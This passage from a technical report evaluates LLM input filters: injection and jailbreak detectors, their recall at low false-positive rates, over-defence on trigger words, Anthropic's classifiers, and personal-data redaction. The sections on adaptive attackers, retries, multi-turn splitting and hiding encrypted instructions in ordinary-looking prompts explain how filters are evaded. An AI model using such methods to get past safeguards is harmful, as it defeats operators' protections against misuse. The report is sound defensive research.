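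More training data would probably help. Jacob and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter detector on subsets of their data, and its recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 62.0% with 1,000 examples to 89.6% with 5,000 and 94.8% with all 20,000. At a 0.05% false-positive rate, recall rose from 20.9% with 1,000 examples to 50.7% with 5,000, then fell to 47.5% with 20,000. More data from the same sources may not help with the few harmless prompts that look most like attacks.

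Akinrele and Gowda suspect that poor calibration explains why detectors with good AUCs have low recall at 1% false positives. A calibrated score of 0.9 means that about 90% of prompts with that score are attacks. They suggest testing temperature scaling, which divides the score z by a constant T before converting it to a probability:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z/T))

Dividing every score by the same positive number can't improve recall at 1% false positives, because recall at that rate depends only on the order of the prompts' scores, which the division doesn't change. The detectors miss attacks because some harmless prompts score higher than those attacks. AUC can remain high when only a small share of harmless prompts score that high, because it averages over all pairs of an attack and a harmless prompt.

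A threshold chosen on familiar prompts may not suit new traffic, even if the detector ranks prompts well. On standard injections, RoBERTa had the best AUC of the four detectors in the table. But with the threshold chosen on familiar prompts, its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and harmless prompts, was 0.64, below the 0.67 for TF-IDF. Calibration would not fix this, because rescaling the scores and choosing the threshold again on the same familiar prompts would produce exactly the same decisions. The operator needs harmless prompts from the application's own traffic to set a suitable threshold.

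### Trigger words and over-defence

LLM Guard's failure on the hard negatives is an example of over-defence, or flagging harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built the NotInject dataset to measure over-defence. They ranked words by frequency in a set of attacks and in a set of harmless prompts, and picked out those that ranked much higher in the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three security experts removed irrelevant words from the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 harmless sentences containing one of the remaining words, 113 containing two and 113 containing three, and people checked them.

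They tested detectors at their default settings on these 339 sentences, on ordinary harmless prompts and on attacks from two benchmarks.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | NotInject sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fmops | 93.5% | 65.4% | 94.4% |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 97.1% | 73.2% | 99.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 48.6% | 13.8% | 43.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 53.2% | 9.1% | 12.4% |
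| Llama Guard 3 | 28.3% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 79.1% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| InjecGuard (their own) | 77.4% | 14.3% | 12.7% |

ProtectAI v2, the classifier inside LLM Guard, shows the effect most clearly. It flagged NotInject sentences three times as often as ordinary prompts. When Li and Liu gave it a question about ignoring a warning in some code, it put most of its attention on "ignore" and classified the question as an injection. A fine-tuned encoder can in principle use the rest of the sentence, but if one word predicts the training labels well enough, training does little to make the encoder do so.

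Trigger words explain much less of Prompt Guard's result, because it also flagged nearly three quarters of the ordinary prompts. Li and Liu compare the open detectors with random guessing, which would flag half of the sentences. That is an odd baseline for a set with no attacks, since a filter that never flags anything gets a perfect score. Llama Guard 3 scores nearly perfectly on NotInject but misses more than 70% of the attacks.

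To reduce over-defence, Li and Liu gave their trained classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged had to be a shortcut. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless examples around those tokens and retrained the classifier from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it flagged fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of attacks it caught rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. An existing method for removing shortcuts reduced false alarms about as much, but the share of attacks caught fell to 65.5%.

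The InjecGuard paper describes its remedy as independent of any over-defence dataset, but the same model wrote both the corrective examples and the NotInject sentences, using the same instructions and the same pattern of one, two or three words. The improvement would therefore probably be smaller on harmless text written by people. InjecGuard also flagged 14.3% of ordinary prompts, which is far too many for a filter that blocks automatically.

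Newer guard models do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports these rates for some of them.

| Detector | One trigger word | Two trigger words | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| LLaDA-Guard (the paper's own) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 5 of the 339 sentences, or 1.5%. Granite did worst in the comparison, flagging 1.8% of sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. These are general safety classifiers that look mainly for harmful content, so the word "ignore" may have little effect on them. Google's ShieldGemma also flagged nothing, but it caught fewer than 5% of attacks in the PromptScreen tests.

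### PromptShield and low false positive rates

Jacob and colleagues' *PromptShield* was an early attempt to judge injection detectors by their recall at low false positive rates. As far as its authors knew, nobody had proposed setting these detectors' thresholds this way before. In their case study, the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of harmless prompts at its default threshold of 0.5. Reducing false positives to about 1% required a threshold of 0.99988, at which it caught 12.8% of attacks. Meta had reported 71% recall at the same false positive rate on its own test data.

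The detectors that Jacob and colleagues trained did far better, and the size of the underlying model made a large difference.

| Underlying model | Parameters | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 184 million | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| FLAN-T5-base | 223 million | 70.7% | 34.7% |
| FLAN-T5-large | 751 million | 55.6% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 67.3% | 30.8% |
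| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 94.8% | 65.3% |

Performance doesn't always improve with model size. FLAN-T5-base beats two larger models at a 1% false-positive rate, perhaps because each figure appears to come from a single training run. The gain at 8 billion parameters is less likely to be due to chance, but a model of that size needs far more computation per prompt than DeBERTa.

Much of PromptShield's advantage over existing detectors probably comes from training on the same four types of constructed attack that appear in the test set, although the two sets use different harmless prompts and linking phrases. InjecGuard, which Li and Liu trained on other data, caught 20.4% of attacks in this test at a 1% false-positive rate. The DeBERTa version of PromptShield, which has the same underlying model, caught about twice as many. Jacob and colleagues also chose their thresholds on the test data,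 and say in hindsight that they should have used separate validation data.

Leaving ordinary chat out of the harmless training data made the detector flag more chat messages, but also helped it find more attacks in application data. At the strictest of four thresholds, recall on application data was 70.9% without chat in the training set and 53.7% with it. A company protecting only a document summariser might prefer a detector trained without chat, but such a detector would be of little use to a model provider.

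Several later studies use the low-false-positive test, including those by Akinrele and Gowda, Alanova and colleagues, and Lan and colleagues. Most of their results are much lower than PromptShield's because they tested detectors on less familiar prompts. Other studies still report results at default thresholds.

### Prompt Guard 2 and a general judge

Datta and Rajasekar report results of this kind for Prompt Guard 2, Meta's successor to Prompt Guard. Each cell below gives recall, then the false positive rate.

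| Test set | Prompt Guard 2, larger | Prompt Guard 2, smaller | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 82.4%, 1.6% | 76.5%, 2.2% | 90.7%, 4.6% |
| BIPIA | 1.5%, 0% | 3.0%, 1.7% | 10.4%, 22.4% |
| ImprovedLLM | 94.2%, 52.4% | 90.5%, 45.9% | 92.2%, 53.0% |
| JavelinBench | 53.3%, 1.0% | 57.3%, 1.0% | 70.0%, 0.4% |

The larger Prompt Guard 2 has nearly the same false positive rate on ToxicChat and JavelinBench, but its recall differs by 29 points. It detected only one of the 67 indirect injections in BIPIA. All three detectors flagged about half of the harmless prompts in ImprovedLLM, the collection on which Galinkin and Sablotny trained their random forest. This suggests that either those prompts closely resemble jailbreaks or some of the labels are wrong.

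JavelinBench is the vendor's own benchmark, and its harmless prompts include some that other filters often mistake for jailbreaks. The vendor's Raudra classifier caught 91.3% of the attacks in it and flagged 1.9% of the harmless prompts. Raudra also had a perfect F1 on attacks from the testing tool garak, but its training data included garak attacks, so that score is weak evidence of how well it detects unfamiliar ones. Across garak and four sets of harmless prompts, GPT-4o's average accuracy was 97.1% and Raudra's was 92.8%, although the paper's text lists Raudra's as the highest.

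Results for the first Prompt Guard show how much the test procedure can matter. Datta and Rajasekar found that it flagged 97.8% of harmless prompts in ToxicChat, while Galinkin and Sablotny had found 2.0%. The model has separate labels for jailbreaks and injections, and perhaps Datta and Rajasekar counted either label as a flag while Galinkin and Sablotny counted only jailbreaks. An operator who blocks prompts with either label could get the 97.8% rate while expecting 2.0%.

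### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers have the narrower job of stopping jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first system. Its developers wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content, used a language model to generate training examples from it, and trained one classifier for prompts and another for answers. To cover a new threat, they can change the constitution and generate new examples.

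All the performance figures are Anthropic's own. The first system refused 0.38% of production traffic and increased computation by 23%, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system's successors. The researchers paid people to attack four versions and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

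| System | Classifier computation (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier: reads the answer together with the prompt | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers, the cheaper one first | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
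| Production version: internal probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The first stage of the production version is a linear classifier like those in the previous section, but it takes the protected model's internal activations as input instead of a separate embedding. The model has already computed those activations, so this stage adds almost no computation. In a December 2025 trial on real traffic, it sent about 5.5% of queries to the second stage, which uses more computation. If the last generation still added 23% to the protected model's computation, the production version would add about 0.8%.

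The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the last-generation system refused only 0.073%. Two of the intermediate systems refused less than the production version. These rates include correct refusals, so the rate of wrong refusals must be lower. At 0.05%, the system refuses 500 of every million queries, compared with the 9,990 wrong flags in the worked example at the start of the report.

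The narrow subject makes that easier, because few people ask a chatbot about anything close to nerve agents. A chemist's harmless questions might be flagged more often. Cunningham and colleagues found that the internal probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, though they don't give the rate.

The evidence that the production version is harder to break is weaker than the table suggests. Testers found one vulnerability in about 198,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. At the old rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. This calculation assumes that the discoveries are independent, which they may not be. The evidence that the production version saves computation is much stronger.

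None of these figures measures recall as the rest of this report uses the term, because nobody knows how many attempts in production traffic were attacks. The successors also aren't purely input filters. Anthropic replaced the prompt classifier with one that checks the prompt and then keeps checking as the model answers, because some harmful requests become recognisable only once the model starts answering.

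### Cost, speed and upkeep

| Filter | Time per prompt | What a reviewer can see | Response to a new attack | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Under 1 ms | The rule that matched | Write a pattern | Those with their own patterns |
| Similarity to stored attacks | Mostly the time to embed the prompt | The stored prompt that matched | Add an example | Those of the embedding model, unevenly |
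| TF-IDF with a linear classifier | About 3 ms | The weight of each word | Collect examples and retrain | Those in the training data |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 15–45 ms | A score | Collect examples, retrain and reset the threshold | Depends on the encoder and its training data |
| Language-model judge | 0.8–8 seconds | A written reason, on request | Edit the instructions | Those the general model handles |

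The judge's range comes from three tests with different models and connections. GPT-4o took about 0.8 to 1.2 seconds in Datta and Rajasekar's test and 7.9 seconds in Li and Liu's, and GPT-5.5 took 3.9 seconds in Lan and colleagues' test. Even the fastest judge adds a noticeable wait if the model can't start until the judge finishes.

Cost differs by a similar factor. An encoder that takes 15 milliseconds per prompt can process a million prompts in about four hours, which costs roughly $4 if the processor costs $1 an hour. A judge that reads 400 tokens per prompt, including its instructions, would cost $400 for the same million prompts at $1 per million tokens. Both prices are illustrative, but the gap would remain large at most realistic prices. Specialised language models such as Llama Guard 3 fall between the two. In Li and Liu's measurements, Llama Guard 3 needed about 23 times as much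 computation per prompt as a DeBERTa classifier.

A judge's written reason is the easiest explanation to read, but the model may have reached its verdict on other grounds. An encoder gives only a score. Li and Liu plotted the encoder's attention to each word, which can suggest which words affected the score. A reviewer can test this by removing a word and scoring the prompt again. Datta and Rajasekar tried replacing the final step with a random forest to make decisions easier to interpret. A forest can show which numbers in the embedding mattered most, but those numbers mean little to a person. The random-forest version caught 52.5% of the attacks in ToxicChat, compared with 98.0% for another of their classifiers.

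Retraining an encoder is fairly quick. Datta and Rajasekar trained most of theirs on 120,021 examples in one to two and a half hours, using a single graphics processor. Collecting good examples takes more work, and adding only attacks can make a classifier flag more harmless text. When Li and Liu added 435 injections in formats that were underrepresented in their training data, such as spreadsheets and log files, recall rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, but the share of harmless NotInject sentences flagged also rose, from 24.8% to 35.7%. Continuing to train that classifier on the 1,000 corrective examples reduced the share only to 31.9%, and they had to retrain from scratch to reach 12.7%. A judge's instructions take minutes to edit, but the operator still has to check how the change affects harmless prompts.

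Language coverage is the least documented part of the comparison. Jacob and colleagues trained PromptShield only on English prompts, while the first Prompt Guard uses a multilingual version of DeBERTa. Neither Akinrele and Gowda nor Datta and Rajasekar report recall by language. A general model used as a judge can usually handle more languages than a small English encoder, but it may not detect attacks in Arabic as reliably as attacks in English.

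## Attackers who adapt and the limits of filtering before the model

An attacker who gets a refusal can change the prompt and try again. Most published recall figures don't account for this because they come from static tests, in which researchers run a fixed set of attacks against the filter. Akinrele and Gowda tested their detectors this way, as did Alanova and colleagues and Li and Liu. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the system responds and revises the attack. Anthropic ran adaptive trials with paid attackers, but such trials are unusual. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), which presents an automated adaptive attacker, notes that most tests of defences use fixed lists.

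*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and comparison of jailbreak filters, used nine sets of attacks. Three were fixed, three were tailored to the protected model but not to the filter, and three were adaptive.

Adaptive attackers have beaten many published defences that did well in static tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares static and adaptive attacks on seven defences against indirect prompt injection, two of them input filters. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the most effective static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most effective adaptive attack 41.8%. The gap was 11.5 points with a Llama model, compared with 20.1 points with Qwen3-4B.

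The comparison isn't quite fair, because the static attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a "vulnerable subset" of 40. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much of the gap comes from adaptation. Adapting doesn't always help. In Wang and colleagues' tests, two of the adaptive attacks, which operate on a single prompt, succeeded 13% and 49% of the time against an unfiltered Llama 3 model. With GuardReasoner, a filter that reasons step by step before deciding, their success rates fell to 3% and 1%.

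### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose a filter catches 92% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. It blocks all of *n* attempts with probability 0.92ⁿ, so at least one gets through with probability

1 − 0.92ⁿ

For ten attempts this is 57%, and for thirty it is 92%. The table gives the same calculation for better filters.

| Recall per attempt | 10 attempts | 30 attempts | 100 attempts |
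|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 57% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

If a filter's recall is *r*, an attacker needs 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) attempts on average to get a prompt through, which is 12.5 attempts at 92% recall and 100 at 99%. A few points of recall therefore matter more against a persistent attacker than they seem to in a static test.

Real attempts are not independent. Most filters give the same prompt the same score every time, so resending it is pointless, and a slightly changed prompt will often get a similar score. Some attackers also have an easier task than others. Suppose a filter catches 99% of attempts by half of all attackers and 85% of attempts by the other half. The average is still 92%, but the average chance of getting through at least once is 45% after ten attempts and 63% after thirty. Such differences between attackers always make the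 chance lower than the simple formula gives, but attackers who can work out what the filter reacts to improve with each refusal, which raises it. The real chance can therefore be above or below the formula's result.

### Passing the filter is not yet a jailbreak

The model may still refuse a prompt that the filter lets through. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the filter allows the prompt and the model then gives a harmful answer. They report both rates, averaged here over the nine sets of attacks on Llama 3. All four filters in the table read only the prompt.

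| Filter | Attacks that passed the filter | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% |
| Llama Guard, first version | 70.4% | 22.7% |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 59.7% | 16.3% |
| WildGuard | 35.2% | 14.3% |
| GuardReasoner | 28.0% | 13.5% |

Llama Guard blocked about 30% of the attacks but lowered the share that succeeded by only one percentage point, because most of the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway. Only about a third of the attacks that passed the filter succeeded, so counting all of them would overstate the danger.

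Changing a prompt to get past a filter may also make the prompt less effective on the model. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) tested this on a defence that includes a search for similar stored attacks. After an automated attacker reworded 1,440 jailbreaks to look less like the stored ones, the share that passed the whole input check fell from 6.9% to 3.3%, and the share that succeeded fell from 4.9% to 1.4%. But the attacker optimised only against the similarity search and stopped once a prompt scored low enough, so an attacker who got feedback from the whole system would probably do better.

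Attackers can also benefit from repeating a prompt, because models usually pick their words partly at random and may refuse it once and answer it the next time. Akinrele and Gowda cite research in which sampling more answers revealed substantially more harmful behaviour than sampling one. A filter that scores each prompt in isolation will keep passing a prompt it has passed once. If that prompt works 10% of the time, sending it ten times gives a 65% chance of at least one harmful answer.

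### Making retries expensive

The operator can respond by monitoring accounts as well as individual prompts. A rate limit caps how many prompts an account can send in a given time. Flags can also accumulate until they trigger an alert or a suspension. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer who temporarily suspends users for repeated suspicious requests, then warns and finally bans them. The developer also adds newly discovered jailbreaks to the training data, so attacks that once worked may later fail.

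If the operator suspends an account after three flags, an attacker facing the 92% filter has a 1 − 0.92³, or 22%, chance of getting a prompt through before the suspension, however many attempts they had planned. Someone who opens a new account after each suspension would need four or five accounts on average. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) acknowledges that the defences it studies depend on a stable account and that attackers may switch accounts. The protection therefore depends largely on how hard it is to open another account, which is very easy with a free chatbot and quite hard with a bank that checks its customers' identity.

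False positives accumulate too. With a false positive rate of 1%, a customer who sends 100 harmless prompts in a month has about an 8% chance of being flagged at least three times. At 0.1%, the chance is about 0.015%. These figures assume that false alarms fall on customers at random, but a security trainer who often quotes attacks could lose access every month. Having a person review flagged accounts before suspending them would prevent some wrongful suspensions.

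Account limits do much less against indirect injection, because the person who planted the text may not have an account. But that person often gets no feedback. A job candidate who hides an instruction in his CV may never learn whether a filter removed it. He could still practise on a filter that anyone can download, and the company would see none of those attempts.

### What the model can read and the filter cannot

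A filter usually uses much less compute than the model it protects, so it usually can't analyze a text as thoroughly. The model may be able to process a language that the filter handles badly, decode an encoded passage or work out what a computer program does. A filter that can't do the same has to classify the text by its surface features.

In the theoretical paper *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish semantic censorship, which restricts what a text means, from syntactic censorship, which restricts the strings it contains. For example, a ban on instructions for tax fraud is semantic, while a ban on a list of slurs is syntactic. Syntactic rules are easy to check, but a text that passes may still have a forbidden meaning.

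Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, a result from 1953. According to the theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. Prompts can contain programs, so no semantic filter can judge every prompt correctly. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and input. It also doesn't rule out a filter that is right about most programs, or one that refuses every program it can't assess.

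Their second result is that an operator who filters answers by meaning has to permit every answer or none. Suppose a model can give only four answers, A, B, C and D, and only D is forbidden. A user could ask the model to swap A and D. An A would then mean the same to that user as D, so the filter must forbid A as well. The same reasoning applies to B and C. The proof assumes that the model can carry out any such transformation on request, and that the filter has no information about which one the user has chosen.

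In the example, though, the user would have to know D already to ask for the swap. A real attacker would need a general method such as encryption, and a filter could block encrypted answers because they look strange. A filter that also checks the prompt could detect the request for a transformation, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result would not apply to such a filter. They offer no equivalent proof for input filters.

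Checks on answers can also work well when the operator knows exactly what to look for, such as a known secret, which is much easier to search for than a harmful meaning. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets the researchers had embedded. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a check on the answers by ordinary application code let no secret through in 15,000 attacks.

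### A theorem about input filters

A filter that blocks whatever it can't interpret would stop encrypted text, but it would also block some legitimate prompts from programmers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a filter isn't always enough, because a forbidden instruction can be hidden in a prompt that looks ordinary. Its main theorem states that for any source of varied, harmless prompts, there exist a source of harmful prompts and a language model that answers them harmfully, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

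The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. One version starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *n*:

r^(2^t) mod n

Without further information, the only known way to get the answer is to do the *t* squarings one after another, so extra processors don't help. But the person who made *n* by multiplying two primes, *p* and *q*, can first reduce the exponent 2^t to its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). For example, let *r* be 2, *t* be 10 and *n* be 55, which is 5 × 11. The exponent is 1,024, and its remainder after division by 4 × 10 is 24. Both 2¹⁰²⁴ and 2²⁴ leave a remainder of 16 when divided by 55. The shortcut saves little work here but an enormous amount when *t* is in the billions.

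In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful instruction with the puzzle's answer as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like random digits. The attacker then generates a harmless-looking prompt with a language model, using these digits in place of the random ones the model normally uses to choose its words. The protected model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

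The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that harmless prompts vary enough to hide a message. Two further theorems cover slower filters, including some that do more computation than the model, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker through a shared secret or a published key. Another covers filters that alter prompts instead of blocking them. It assumes a kind of watermark that survives the filter's edits, and nobody has yet built one with a full proof that it works.

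This has little bearing on ordinary attackers. The theorem shows that there is some model a fast filter can't protect, and Ball and colleagues admit that their example may be contrived. Commercial models don't search prompts for hidden puzzles and solve them. The result gives no recall figure and is compatible with a filter that catches 99% of the attacks a bank receives. The paper concludes that filtering harmful inputs without access to the model's internals is impossible in principle. This is true in the sense that no such filter can be guaranteed to work for every possible model, but the theorem doesn't establish it for any particular model in use.

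Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, such as a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had looked theoretical until someone used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. This is a good reason not to promise that a filter will stop every attack. The theorem does not rule out a filter with about as much computing power as the model, which is expensive, or one that reads the model's internal state, as Anthropic's production classifier does.

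### Requests spread over a conversation

A filter that reads one message at a time gives a message the same score whatever came before it. A fraudster might ask for a polite letter from a bank in one message and a simple payment page in another. Honest customers ask for both, so the filter can't block the fraudster's messages without blocking the customers' messages too. More computing power wouldn't solve this, because neither message on its own contains evidence of fraud.

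*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compared monitors that see only the latest message with monitors that see the whole conversation so far. On harmful requests split into parts, seeing the whole conversation raised the AUC for all nine models tested, by 0.033 to 0.089. With Llama 3.1 70B, it rose from 0.904 to 0.968. Many of the parts must have looked suspicious on their own, because the single-message monitors did better than might be expected. The data are synthetic, and a careful attacker might choose parts that look more innocent.

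*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that processes conversations with less computation. It condenses each message into a compact representation and then compares the messages, returning to the details only where necessary. The detector reached an F1 of 0.94 on 14,038 conversations, 0.07 higher than Claude Opus 4.7, with half as many false positives. The researchers work for the security company Zscaler, and the reported score comes from finished conversations, not from tests against an attacker who adapts to the detector.

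Filters can be much less effective against attackers who adapt. The third adaptive attack in Wang and colleagues' tests, which unfolds over several messages, succeeded 91% of the time without a filter and 92% of the time with GuardReasoner checking prompts. It succeeded 95% or 96% of the time against three filters that could take the conversation history into account and also checked the model's answers. A filter has to see the whole conversation to catch some attacks, but these results show that this isn't sufficient.

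An attacker can also put each part of a request in a separate conversation, so a filter that checks whole conversations won't process them together. Glukhov and colleagues point out that this requires the attacker to know how to divide the task and reassemble the answers, which may be most of the difficulty. Monitoring the account would reveal some of these attempts, unless the attacker spreads them over several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) used simulated traffic to test a monitor that connects activity across accounts. The monitor caught 65.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1.47%, compared with 55% for a standard monitor at the same rate.

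## Finding personal data in a prompt

People seldom disguise their own details, so adaptive attackers matter much less here than for jailbreaks. Personal data is hard to find because it takes many forms. Payment card numbers follow strict rules, phone numbers follow looser ones that differ between countries, and a person's name can be almost any word. Filters therefore combine several kinds of detector, and their accuracy varies greatly with the type of data.

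### Patterns and checksums

Regular expressions suit identifiers with a fixed format. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses seven to remove contact details from US resumes. Some of the patterns match more text than they remove. The ZIP code pattern matches a two-letter state code followed by five or nine digits but removes only the digits, so it removes the 38103 in "TN 38103" and leaves five-digit numbers that don't follow a state code. The birth date pattern requires "DOB" or "Date of birth" before the date, so it leaves employment dates in place. A company in another country would have to write its own patterns for local phone numbers and addresses.

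Some identifiers contain a check digit, which lets a filter reject most numbers that merely have the right length. Payment cards use the Luhn check. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The number passes if the sum is a multiple of 10. In the standard test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits are the 4 and seven of the 1s, which give 8 + 14 = 22. The other eight 1s add 8, so the sum is 30 and the number passes.

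One in ten random strings of digits also passes the check. If a shop uses random sixteen-digit order numbers, the check wrongly accepts about 100 in every 1,000 as card numbers, or fewer if the filter also requires the first digits to belong to a card company. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026), a filter that runs on the user's own device, applies a similar check to US bank routing numbers, with the same one-in-ten rate of accidental matches.

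A checksum can also cause misses. The Luhn check detects every single-digit error, so a 16-digit card number with one mistyped digit always fails. A filter that masks only numbers that pass the check will send the fifteen correct digits to the model. Phone numbers, birth dates and US Social Security numbers have no check digit.

### Context words and known names

When a format is too loose to identify personal data on its own, a filter can also check nearby words. Jathanna's pattern for driving licences matches only if a phrase such as "license number" occurs within 60 characters. This avoids masking every short code in a prompt, but it misses a licence number that the user pastes in without such a phrase.

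Names have no fixed format, but an application often has a record of whose data it is handling. A bank's assistant can look up the logged-in customer's name and search the message for it. Yashwant and colleagues call this the known-entity rule. Their version ignores case and looks for the full name and each part of it with at least two letters. It takes almost no compute and works as well for rare names as for common ones. However, it misses nicknames and misspellings, and for a customer called Will May it would probably mask every "will" and "may" in the message.

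To find everyone else named in the text, a filter needs named-entity recognition (NER), which uses a trained model to mark the names of people, places and organisations. The model uses the surrounding words, so it can recognise names it never saw in training. Many tools use spaCy, an open-source language library with ready-made NER models. SpaCy makes different mistakes from pattern matching. Yashwant and colleagues found that it sometimes extended a person's name across a line break into the address below, and that it mistook the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person.

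A general language model can do the same job from written instructions. It might list the personal data it finds, which a program then searches for in the prompt, or it might rewrite the whole prompt with the data masked. Rewriting may also change other words. If the model runs on another company's servers, the check discloses the data it is supposed to protect.

### How Presidio combines its detectors

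Microsoft Presidio, the open-source toolkit in most of the tests below, runs many detectors, called recognizers, over the same text. Recognizers can use rules, trained models or both. Each one returns the type of data it found, where the match starts and ends, and a confidence score. *Hardening x402* (2026), a paper on removing personal data from payments by AI agents, points out that these scores are not probabilities. It reports that pattern recognizers return 0.85 or 1.0 depending on the checksum, while scores for names come from the spaCy model. A name and a card number that both score 0.85 may therefore not be equally reliable matches.

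Developers can give a loose pattern a low starting score and let context words raise it. The settings that Tessl, a third-party site, lists for Presidio add 0.35 if a context word occurs among the five words before the match, and raise the result to at least 0.4. Suppose a pattern for eight-digit account numbers starts at 0.1. The score rises to 0.45 in "my account is 48213377" but stays at 0.1 in "48213377 is my account", because these settings don't cover words after the match.

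Presidio then discards matches that score below a threshold. The default is 0, according to Microsoft's reference pages, so both sentences would produce a match. Yashwant and colleagues set the threshold to 0.4, which keeps only one of the two matches, and the software company deepset uses 0.35 in its integration. Two companies that both use Presidio may therefore mask quite different text.

A filter also needs a rule for overlapping matches. Presidio drops a match that lies inside a higher-scoring match of the same type, but matches of different types can still overlap, as when the domain in an email address also looks like a web address. Yashwant and colleagues sort matches by starting position, put the longer one first when two start at the same place, and skip any match that overlaps one already accepted. Jathanna instead masks each match before the next pattern runs, so the order of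 the patterns matters. If a pattern for five-digit ZIP codes ran too early, it could mask part of a nine-digit bank number and leave the rest readable.

A reviewer can trace how the filter reached its result, as with the weighted rules for attacks. Microsoft's *The Presidio-analyzer decision process* explains how to log which recognizer and pattern produced a match, which context words raised its score, and what the score was before and after each step.

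### A test on 100 resumes

Yashwant and colleagues compared four designs on 100 synthetic resumes for warehouse jobs. Each resume had nine pieces of personal data to remove, 900 in total, and six useful terms to keep, such as skills and employers. All four designs used the known-entity rule for the applicant's name. They differed in how they found everything else:

- regular expressions only;
- Presidio, with extra patterns for addresses, ZIP codes and birth dates;
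- a hybrid, in which Presidio finds only names and regular expressions do the rest;
- a fast hybrid, which replaces Presidio with spaCy's NER component alone.

| Design | Personal data caught | Median time | 95th percentile | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 88.9% | 0.20 ms | 0.49 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Presidio | 100% | 37.59 ms | 49.96 ms | 5.0 s |
| Hybrid | 100% | 30.23 ms | 43.42 ms | 1.4 s |
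| Fast hybrid | 100% | 13.48 ms | 17.10 ms | 1.7 s |

All four kept all 600 useful terms. The regular expressions missed 100 values, all of them names of the applicants' references, one in each resume. The system did not have those names in advance, and no pattern could describe them.

The timings are a good argument for using NER. In the workload that Yashwant and colleagues used for comparison, a call to the language model took a median of 9,120 milliseconds, so even Presidio added only 0.41% to the wait. They estimate that the fast hybrid would need about 135 milliseconds for a document ten times as long, or 1.5% of the median call time. Start-up time matters mainly for services that often start from scratch. Presidio ran before the two hybrids, which probably made the hybrids' start-up times look shorter than they really are.

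The accuracy figures are much less informative about other applications. The 88.9% is eight types of data detected out of nine. Without the known-entity rule, the regular expressions would also have missed the applicants' first and last names, and the figure would have been 66.7%. If each resume had named two more references, the figure would have been 72.7% even with the rule.

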